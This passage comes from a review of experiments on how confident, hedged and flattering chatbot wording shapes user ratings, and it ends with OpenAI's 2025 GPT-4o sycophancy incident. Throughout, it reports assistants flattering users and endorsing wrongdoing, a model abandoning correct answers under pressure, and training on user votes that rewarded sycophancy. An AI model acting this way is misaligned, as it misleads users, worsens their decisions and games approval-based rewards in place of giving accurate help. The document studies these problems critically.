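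The robustness value is also a poor way to choose between representations, although Lin and colleagues suggest using it to compare them. An analyst of the 200 answers who ignored quality would get an estimate of −0.7, with σ = 2.03 and ν = 2. This estimate has the wrong sign, but its robustness value is 0.17, higher than the 0.15 for the correct estimate. Confounding made the estimate larger in magnitude, which makes it look more robust. For that analyst, the product C_Y × C_D for the omitted quality is 0.29, more than enough to reverse the sign. The bound is therefore informative only if the analyst has a realistic idea of what was omitted.

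In a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues computed the number of "helpful" votes on Amazon reviews from ten categories of words. As they added categories to the representation, the estimates became more accurate and the robustness values rose. This result is reassuring when the added categories are the ones that affect the outcome.

### What ratings of chatbot answers would require

None of the causal tests above used a rating of a chatbot's answer as the outcome. Their real outcomes were timely replies to complaints, feelings about political candidates, and weight loss reported on Reddit. The other outcomes were simulated. Feldman and colleagues had chatbots write the texts, but no person judged them. Wedgwood and colleagues used votes on chatbot answers but made none of the causal adjustments. The test with candidate biographies comes closest to rating a chatbot's answer, because people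 read a text and scored it from 0 to 100, much as in PRISM.

A developer could apply Imai and Nakamura's method even if the assistant is a closed model, by having an open model repeat the assistant's answers and saving the open model's internal numbers. The open model would have to repeat each answer exactly, which is easier for a short biography than for a long answer with code or tables.

The representation would have to cover the prompt as well as the answer, since the same compliment suits some questions and not others. It would also have to cover the user, unless the researcher assigns the questions to raters. Lin and colleagues assume that all confounders are in the text, which is reasonable when annotators get texts at random but not when people rate their own conversations.

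Correctness may be the hardest confounder to capture. A representation records that one answer names Jacob Zuma as president and another names Cyril Ramaphosa, but not which of them is right. A network could learn which is right from ratings if thousands of people asked the same question, but with thousands of different questions, it will mostly learn what good answers sound like. A separate accuracy score would help if it has few errors.

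The formulas are written for one text and one outcome, so they have to be adapted for votes between two answers. An analyst could use the difference between the two answers' representations, as Wedgwood and colleagues do, but would have to check overlap for pairs instead of single answers.

The methods also need a lot of data. With 5,291 ratings, the margin of error for military background was about 3.3 points on the 100-point scale. Reducing it to one point would take about 59,000 ratings if everything else stayed the same. A large voting site could collect that many, but many effects of wording may be smaller than one point. In PRISM, for example, the estimated effect of stock phrases of validation was less than a point.

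## Experiments on confident and hedged wording

Researchers who control the wording of an answer can measure the effect of that wording without representing the text numerically. If they also check the answer for errors, they can compare what people believe about it with what is true. Several groups have done this for assertive wording and for hedges, phrases that signal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but".

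### Perceived errors and actual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. For some texts, a hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". For others, it told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. The remaining texts had no instruction about tone. One group of paid raters scored the texts' quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the texts sounded.

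Telling a model to sound unfamiliar with a topic may also change how often it is wrong, so Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 answers themselves. They used these checks to estimate the actual error rate and compared it with the rate the raters perceived. If tone changed only how often the model was wrong, and not how raters judged its answers, the two rates would rise and fall together.

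| Wording | Factual errors, raters' count | Factual errors, researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked fewer assertive answers than cautious ones as wrong, while the researchers marked about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones as wrong. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either they seldom did or they stopped checking when an answer sounded confident.

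Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 48 cautious, 59 ordinary and 57 assertive answers, and found factual errors in 6, 12 and 14 of them respectively. With so few answers, the rise in actual errors could be chance. But chance can't explain why raters found errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have influenced their own count.

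The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole instruction, not of tone alone.

Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness raises the score or good answers sound more assertive. Another of their tests suggests that general impressions affect judgments of accuracy. When raters saw an answer to the wrong question, they marked it as less factual, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. General impressions may also have affected the accuracy scores that clinicians gave on the medical platform.

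### Hedges and users' decisions

Perceived accuracy matters mainly because people act on it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured both people's opinions of an AI system and their decisions. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including a web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers from July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

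One group saw the answers without hedges. In the first-person group, half of the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the impersonal group, half opened with a phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
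|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI and less willing to use it, but they also raised the share of correct final answers by 8.9 percentage points. All of these differences from the group without hedges are statistically significant, while those for impersonal hedges are not. A developer who went by the ratings would remove the first-person hedges, and users would make more mistakes. (A penalty on length during training also discourages hedges, since they take up words.)

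Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from participants being warier of the AI in general. Within the first-person group, participants got 75.7% of the questions right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, both well above the 63.9% in the group without hedges. Confidence in the AI's answer, however, depended on whether that answer had a hedge, falling from 3.88 to 3.44 when it did. An analyst who compared hedged with unhedged answers from the same system would therefore see the lower confidence ratings but miss most of the gain in accuracy.

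### A hedge is part of an answer's quality

Removing a hedge can change the quality of an answer, whereas a compliment can be removed without changing the facts. Removing "I'm not sure" from a wrong answer makes it worse, because the user loses a justified warning, but removing it from a right answer may make it better. Researchers have no general way to remove hedges while keeping quality fixed, so an average effect of hedging on ratings is hard to interpret without knowing which answers were hedged.

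Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 70 are right. A user who can't tell which are right rates every unhedged answer 8 and every hedged one 6. The user accepts all the unhedged answers and half of the hedged ones, then researches the other half and finds the right answer 60% of the time.

| Hedged answers | Right answers among them | Mean rating | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.0 | 70 |
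| All 100 | 70 | 6.0 | 65 |
| 30 chosen at random | 21 | 7.4 | 68.5 |
| 30, mainly wrong ones | 6 | 7.4 | 76 |

When the model hedges every answer, its rating falls by 2 points and the user makes five fewer correct decisions. When it hedges mainly the wrong answers, its rating falls by 0.6 points, but the user makes six more correct decisions. Hedging at random produces the same mean rating as hedging mainly the wrong answers (last two rows), but it makes decisions slightly worse. Ratings that people give before they know the truth therefore can't distinguish random hedging from well-targeted hedging.

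In this example, the change in the number of correct decisions is

H · s · (q − a),

where H is the number of hedged answers, s is the share of them that the user sets aside, q is how often the user's own research is right, and a is how often the hedged answers are right. For the well-targeted hedges this is 30 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 6. A hedge improves decisions only if the user has something better to rely on than the answer it is attached to.

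The formula helps explain why random hedges worked for Kim and colleagues. Their AI was right half of the time, while people without it got 74.2% of the questions right, so relying on it less tended to improve accuracy. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered it by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2 points, respectively. If these figures also held for an assistant that is right 70% of the time, hedging every answer would change accuracy by 0.7 × (−3.0) + 0.3 × 8.4 = +0.4 points with first-person hedges and by −3.6 points with impersonal ones. The estimates are noisy, but they suggest that the benefit of random hedges would shrink or reverse with a more accurate assistant.

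### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges also differ in strength. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase may have had only about 25 judgments, and part of the surprising 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance.

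In their experiment on explanation length, Steyvers and colleagues also varied how confident the wording was, by instructing language models to say that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure of an answer. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Answers with no explanation had about 9 words. In all, 179 participants each judged 40 answers.

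Steyvers and colleagues found that each step up in an answer's stated confidence made participants think it more likely to be right. Extra length had the same effect, but it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, where 0.5 is guessing.

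The unsure explanations often included reasons for doubt. In one physics example, the response expressed doubt about a correct answer "because the carts may have different velocities before and after the collision". Someone who trusted that answer less may have been reacting to the muddled physics instead of the hedge. The versions without an explanation are a better test of wording because they differ only in the phrase that states the model's confidence.

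The models' internal probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The explanations therefore left out useful information about the models' accuracy. To estimate how much better wording could help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

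However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. These were specialist questions, and participants had little knowledge of their own to use instead. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. In the formula, q was no higher than a, so even a well-placed warning couldn't help. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had a better alternative because they could search the web.

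*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the targeting of hedges directly. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one and places it. The person can't see the AI's choice and has to rely on its message. The researchers randomly assigned 210 participants to five versions of the same recorded moves. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Participants said how confident the AI sounded, how likely the move was to be right, and whether they would accept it.

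One version kept the original message, and another added a precise description of the piece. Two more included both this description and hedges. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct pieces to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged the moves on which the AI's reported beliefs were most spread out.

| | Original | Described | Hedges on wrong moves | Hedges from the AI's own uncertainty |
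|---|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Estimated chance the move was right | 77.6 | 67.3 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| Right moves accepted | 79.0% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| Wrong moves accepted | 78.3% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Well-targeted hedges cut the acceptance of wrong moves to 36.4%, close to the 30.1% in a fifth group that could see the board. The AI sounded about equally unsure with either kind of hedge, but people made good decisions (accepting a right move or rejecting a wrong one) on about 67% of moves with the well-targeted hedges and 54% with hedges from the AI's own uncertainty. With the description alone, they did so on 56%.

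The AI's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong. The researchers used it to choose 42 moves to hedge, and 29 of them (69%) were wrong, hardly better than the 64% expected from hedging at random. When they hedged a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often than in the version without any hedges (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance, though this difference is small enough to be chance.

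Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly targeted hedges can do more harm than good. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that well-targeted hedges help, because the decision measures did not differ significantly between the hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty and the description alone. The well-targeted hedges are also an upper limit, since no assistant can identify all of its wrong answers. Participants only said what they would do, so the experiment didn't test how they would act in a live game.

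The effect of a warning also depends on which part of the answer it applies to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single words, for relations within the answer and for the answer as a whole. Such markings are meant to make users more careful, but marking single words increased agreement with the AI, and marking relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, as if the answer had already been checked.

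### When people find out whether the answer was right

People usually rate an answer before they know whether it is right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 5,151 US adults to each rate one chatbot answer before and after being told whether it was right. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers had no sign of how reliable they were. Others came with source icons, a label or percentage showing high or low confidence, or sources together with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

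Before participants learned which answers were right, they had no way to check and rated right and wrong answers almost equally accurate, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a 5-point scale. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. The type of indicator had small effects on trust, with significant differences of at most 0.16 standard deviations. Once participants learned which answers were right, they trusted those answers 1.9 standard deviations more than the wrong ones, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. The comparisons between indicator types don't measure the effect of sounding confident, because they average the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each indicator, whose effects may cancel out.

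Repeated feedback can also change how people interpret an AI's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right over 50 rounds. The only useful clue was the AI's confidence, given as a percentage rather than a verbal hedge, and people learned the truth after each judgment. The AI was overconfident for some participants, underconfident for others, and about as accurate as its confidence implied for a third group. People with the overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, when they did about as well as the other two groups.

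Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's belief that it is right. The number b is general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. Each surprise shifts both numbers a little. People started with b at about 0.6, so they took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65%.

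In a fourth group, the AI was more often right when it stated low confidence, and 44% of the participants never learned to use this, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The other three groups' results suggest that a single-session experiment may overstate how long confident wording keeps its appeal. But chatbot users seldom find out immediately whether each answer was right, so they would probably learn much more slowly. If an assistant hedges every answer equally, c never changes, so its users can learn how often it is right overall but can't use its hedges to decide which answers to check.

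## Randomized conversations with flattering and critical assistants

Praise flatters only the person it addresses, so several research groups have randomly assigned people to discuss their own opinions or quarrels with an assistant that either flattered them or didn't.

### Siding with the user or against them

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Cheng and colleagues, whose October 2025 preprint describes two of them in detail. *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, with three experiments (The Decoder) and more than 2,400 participants (Scientific American, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

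In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes from a Reddit forum and imagined being the person who posted it. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters, and its replies served as the sycophantic answers. For the critical answers, GPT-4o rewrote these replies to reach the opposite verdict, using the Reddit commenters' arguments and keeping the style of the original reply. It also wrote a version of each answer in the voice of a close friend, which made four answers per dispute. Each participant read one.

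In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two assistants, both powered by GPT-4o. One assistant was instructed to see the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to see them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both otherwise had the same instructions, which were to be polite and empathic, stay on the topic, and suggest no action unless the user asked about one.

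Participants then rated the assistant and their own conduct on scales from 1 to 7, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic assistant, and includes 95% intervals where the preprint gives them. Each value in the middle column is the sum of two published coefficients.

| Rating | Read an answer, impersonal style | Read an answer, friendly style | Live conversation |
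|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.22 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Would use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.26 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.09 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | −0.02 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +2.00 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
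| Willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.55 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the assistant again. For the reading experiment, these percentages are averages across the two styles. The preprint reports the 9% beside a coefficient of 0.64, but that coefficient applies only to the impersonal style. The average difference in quality across both styles is 0.42 points.

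When the answers sounded like a close friend, sycophancy hardly changed how people rated the assistant. All four differences in ratings are small enough to be chance if they are about as precise as those for the impersonal style. But sycophancy affected how far people thought they were in the right as much as before. Only two of the four gaps between the styles are statistically significant, those for moral trust and for using the assistant again, so the evidence that style changes the effect on ratings is suggestive rather than firm.

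The wording of the answers may explain this. The impersonal critical answer to the man at Christmas calls his actions "poorly thought out" and adds that such insensitivity may be why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The friendly version also tells him he was wrong, but says he probably meant no harm and promises to be there for him. Some of the 0.64 may therefore be a penalty for harshness. Tone probably doesn't explain everything, because both live assistants were instructed to be polite and the sycophantic one still scored 0.46 points higher. Their tone may still have differed, though, since it is hard to criticize someone as warmly as one can endorse them.

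### What random assignment secures

The live experiment randomly assigned about 400 people to each group, so confounders such as easier questions or more generous raters probably had little effect. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted for the kind of conflict and for participants' age, personality and attitudes to AI, the estimates barely changed, as expected.

The treatment still combines several changes, because the instruction changed the verdict, and the verdict changed much of the content. Replies from the sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and fewer than 10% of them raised that person's point of view. A participant who preferred this assistant may have liked its praise, its verdict or how little it said about the other person. Adjusting for these differences in content would not isolate the effect of the praise, because the assignment caused them,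 which makes them mediators. The differences also build up in a live chat, since a user who has just been told they were right will write a different next message from one who has been told they were wrong.

Cheng and colleagues ran several checks that bear on this problem, but none separates the verdict from the arguments for it. The reading experiment varied style, which is only one of the differences between the assistants. A comparison with commercial models tested whether the sycophantic assistant was realistic. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic assistant did and far more often than the critical one. The experiment therefore compared something close to an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to find the user at fault.

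Participants seem not to have noticed that the sycophantic assistant was meant to agree with them. In their written comments, 7% of its users called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of the critical assistant's users.

It is also unclear how much of the difference in quality ratings is undeserved. The live experiment had no equivalent of the Reddit verdicts, and the researchers sought ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in which a reasonable person could take either side. Both assistants' verdicts were set before the conversation began. If an assistant called a forgivable act morally unacceptable, its answer was bad, and users may have been right to rate it lower.

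With only two assistants, we also can't tell how much of the difference in ratings comes from users rewarding flattery and how much comes from users penalizing condemnation. The 9% difference implies average quality ratings of roughly 5.1 for the critical assistant and 5.6 for the sycophantic one. If a balanced assistant would have scored 5.1, the whole difference is a gain from siding with the user, but if it would have scored 5.6, the difference is a penalty for attacking the user. If it would have scored 6, a developer could raise ratings by making the sycophantic assistant more balanced.

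The reading experiment also used only 16 texts about four disputes, so one clumsy text could shift a result, even though the 804 participants make the averages precise. The live experiment is better here because everyone brought their own conflict. But it excluded 881 of the 1,713 people recruited, mostly or entirely because they had no memory closely matching one of four kinds of conflict, so its results may not extend to other kinds.

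### Agreement without praise, and praise without agreement

Researchers can vary the bundled behaviors separately to measure the effect of each. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied two of them, agreement and praise. They had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Opinions on self-driving cars had divided almost evenly in a pretest.

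Every version began with a neutral overview and then asked for the user's opinion. Two versions adapted to that opinion, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version was warm and full of compliments, and the other was professional and avoided praise. Because Sun and Wang assigned the four versions at random, they could estimate the effects of agreement and praise, each with and without the other.

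The clearest interaction effect was on perceived authenticity. Participants rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot seemed, and Sun and Wang reversed the scores so that 7 means most authentic.

| Chatbot's stance | No compliments | Compliments |
|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| Adapts to the user's opinion | 4.09 | 3.55 |

Agreeing with the user raised perceived authenticity by 0.38 points when the chatbot gave no compliments, but lowered it by 0.48 points when it did. These effects nearly cancel, so an experiment that tested only agreement, with compliments in half the conversations, would have shown almost no effect. Comparing only the fully sycophantic chatbot with the plain, balanced one would have shown a difference of just 0.16 points and hidden both effects.

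Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither the rise of 0.38 nor the fall of 0.48 is clearly different from zero by itself. Only the difference between them is significant (p = 0.033).

Participants' comments fit the pattern. Among people whose chatbot both agreed with and praised them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed without praise thought it did so because he was making good points. People seem more likely to take agreement for an honest judgment when it comes without compliments, which makes it harder to rely on users to detect sycophancy themselves.

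Other reactions did not depend on the combination in this way. People felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when the chatbot agreed with them (2.09 against 2.75), and compliments gave them a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56). Sycophancy can therefore make a chatbot both more pleasant and less believable, and its effect on an overall rating will depend on which of these the question makes users think about.

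Sun and Wang conclude that agreement combined with compliments lowers trust, but their evidence is indirect. They estimate how the assignment affected perceived authenticity and how authenticity was associated with trust, then multiply the two estimates. They did not randomize authenticity, though, and a person who enjoyed the chat may rate the chatbot as both more sincere and more trustworthy. This would partly confound the association between authenticity and trust, just as the link between length and verdict can be confounded in AlpacaEval.

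Each component also still combines multiple changes, though fewer. The version without praise had instructions to use concise, professional language, so it differed in formality too, as Sun and Wang acknowledge. Participants noticed only a slight difference in praise, with average scores of 4.97 and 4.81 for how complimentary the chatbot seemed. A chatbot that agrees by leaving out half the facts differs in the information it gives as well as in its stance.

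In another experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of information and validation separately. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, one-sided facts were the main reason people became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversations. If that holds more widely, a developer could remove much of the harm by restoring the missing facts, and ratings would drop little as long as the assistant stayed kind. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this, since people rated its friendly critical answers nearly as highly as the sycophantic ones.

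### Ratings that rise and then fall

Validation also comes in degrees. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers to people in conflicts at five levels:

- **Critical** answers question the user's view.
- **Neutral** answers neither support nor oppose it.
- **Affirmative** answers are polite and mildly warm, and validate the user to a limited extent.
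- **Sycophantic** answers praise the user and take their side.
- **Hyper-sycophantic** answers glorify the user's view.

In one group, 501 people read a series of personal conflicts, and in another, 502 people read a series of conflicts at work. Each conflict came with an AI's answer at one of the levels, and the participants rated how sycophantic, trustworthy, competent and warm the AI seemed.

Perceived sycophancy rose across the levels, most sharply from affirmative to sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative answers and then fell, most visibly in conflicts at work. Warmth also peaked at the affirmative level in most cases, but in relationship conflicts it rose again for the most extreme flattery, perhaps because people who feel hurt take even exaggerated support as a sign of care.

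With a curve of this shape, the effect of validation on trust depends on which levels are compared. Trust rises from criticism to mild support, then falls as support becomes flattery. Two well-run experiments on "sycophancy" could therefore find opposite effects because one compared flattery with criticism and the other compared it with mild support. A linear regression on such data could estimate an effect near zero even though people react strongly to both extremes.

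The point at which ratings start to fall is less certain than the general shape. Participants read written scenarios about other people's conflicts, and people may find flattery harder to resist when the conflict is their own. Participants also rated several answers each, so they could compare effusive answers with restrained ones, which someone who uses a single assistant cannot do. The questionnaire may also have made them suspicious of flattery, because it included a question about whether the AI was siding with the user just to please them. Each of these features probably makes the fall steeper than it would be in ordinary use.

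The levels also don't isolate one feature. A sycophantic answer contains more praise than an affirmative one and is more one-sided. The fall in trust could come from either change or, as the results on authenticity suggest, from the combination of praise and agreement.

### The default assistant as the comparison

A developer usually wants to know what would happen if its current assistant became more or less sycophantic, so the experiment needs the current assistant as one of its groups. For this group, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used GPT-5.4-mini without instructions about sycophancy. The other groups used the same model with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective instructions told it to put accuracy before agreement and to point out problems in the user's reasoning, while remaining respectful.

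In one experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a 5-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But the default version scored highest on satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective version) and on trust (4.26, against 3.73).

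Subtracting the published adjusted differences from one another shows how much the apparent effect of sycophancy depends on the comparison:

| Version | Compared with | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly sycophantic | objective | +0.81 | +0.52 |
| Strongly sycophantic | default | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Mildly sycophantic | objective | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Mildly sycophantic | default | −0.07 | −0.17 |

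Both sycophantic versions look clearly more successful with users than the objective version, but neither shows a significant gain over the default. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 points in either direction, so it doesn't establish that satisfaction falls once an assistant becomes more sycophantic than the default.

The default version, which was given no instruction, is not a neutral baseline because it keeps whatever behaviour earlier training left in the model. On one benchmark, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

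Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that extra sycophancy lowered perceived usefulness and enjoyment, also started from an ordinary assistant. They used the same instructions in both conditions, except that one version also encouraged the chatbot to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards and in their reasons for it. Adding this instruction is a much narrower change than switching between endorsing and condemning the user, and it is closer to a change that a developer might make. They also chose at random whether GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o wrote the replies.

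The five-level study and Naveed and Fain's results both support Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that current models may already be near the level users prefer. Cheng and colleagues' result is also consistent with this, since one of their assistants resembled a typical default model and the other a harsh critic.

Naveed and Fain call their result an accuracy-approval gap. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers right, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. The four versions did about equally well on ordinary test questions, so the instructions had changed how susceptible the model was to pressure rather than its knowledge.

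However, the gap is between accuracy on one task and approval on another. Participants discussed contested policies, which have no agreed correct answer, and never saw an assistant abandon a correct fact. They may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it, and Naveed and Fain say that their design can't separate the two. People might well forgive some bluntness in an assistant that had just kept them from making a mistake.

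Disagreement may have had one benefit. People became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default. Whether that is a benefit depends on how good their reasons had been. In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails with help from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average and those with the default about 9, but an automatic grader's scores for the final emails did not differ significantly. The writing tasks were easy, so better criticism could do little to improve the emails.

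### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* applies the same reasoning to claims about harm, where the assumed alternative can determine whether a chatbot's effect appears harmful or beneficial. Tappin accepts that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues measure the effect of a more sycophantic assistant compared with a less sycophantic one. But they don't measure the effect of asking a chatbot about a quarrel compared with what people would otherwise have done, which might be to call a friend who may be more sycophantic than either assistant.

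The comparison between chatbots and people has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorse users' actions far more often than humans do, but the humans were mainly strangers on Reddit, along with some advice columnists, whom few people consult when they can complain to a spouse.

Tappin's examples from mental health show how much the choice of comparison can matter. In one experiment on loneliness, 15 minutes of conversation with GPT-3 helped about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, but more than watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts, neither of which helped. A trial of a therapy chatbot compared it with a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, which would inflate the chatbot's apparent benefit. An assistant told to condemn the user could inflate the apparent appeal of flattery in the same way.

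*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how the conclusion about a chatbot can depend on what it is compared with. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of three numbers, using examples from a chatbot. With the default chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, similar to the 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses, but 29.5% found it when the examples were random sequences that fitted the rule. The default chatbot therefore looks harmful only in comparison with the random examples. Users' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random examples, even though people given random examples found the rule more often.

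Tappin notes that no alternative is correct for every purpose. A developer deciding whether to make its assistant less flattering should compare the proposed version with the one it would otherwise release, using the questions its users ask. A regulator asking whether flattering chatbots harm people needs to know what those people would do without them, which an experiment with two versions of a chatbot can't show.

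## What happens when models are trained on ratings or corrected ratings

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on May 2, in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

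OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and the votes probably added to the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Neither account mentions a version trained without the votes, so this is the company's informed judgment and not a measured effect.

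OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its evaluations measured it. The company released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

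### What the A/B test measured

OpenAI's A/B tests track votes, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. If the company assigned users at random, as is normal in such tests, the difference between the groups estimates the combined effect of everything that changed between the versions. In a hypothetical example, the new version raises the share of thumbs-up votes by 2 percentage points. Better use of memory might have added 2 points while flattery had no effect, or flattery might have added 3 points while less candid answers subtracted 1. The test could not distinguish these cases, and a larger test would only estimate the 2-point total more precisely.

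OpenAI could have trained versions with and without the voting signal to find out how much it contributed. Because the three changes may interact, this could take up to eight versions, one for each combination. The comparison would still measure the effect of the voting signal as a whole, which may have changed the answers' length and tone as well as their flattery. Isolating the effect of flattery would require another step, such as removing the praise from the new model's answers and collecting new ratings.

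The votes also helped to train the model and then to judge it. A model trained to win thumbs-up votes should do well on a test that counts them, however it wins them. The favorable result was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved.

Users may also have liked the update for reasons other than its flattery, since extra sycophancy made an assistant less enjoyable in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

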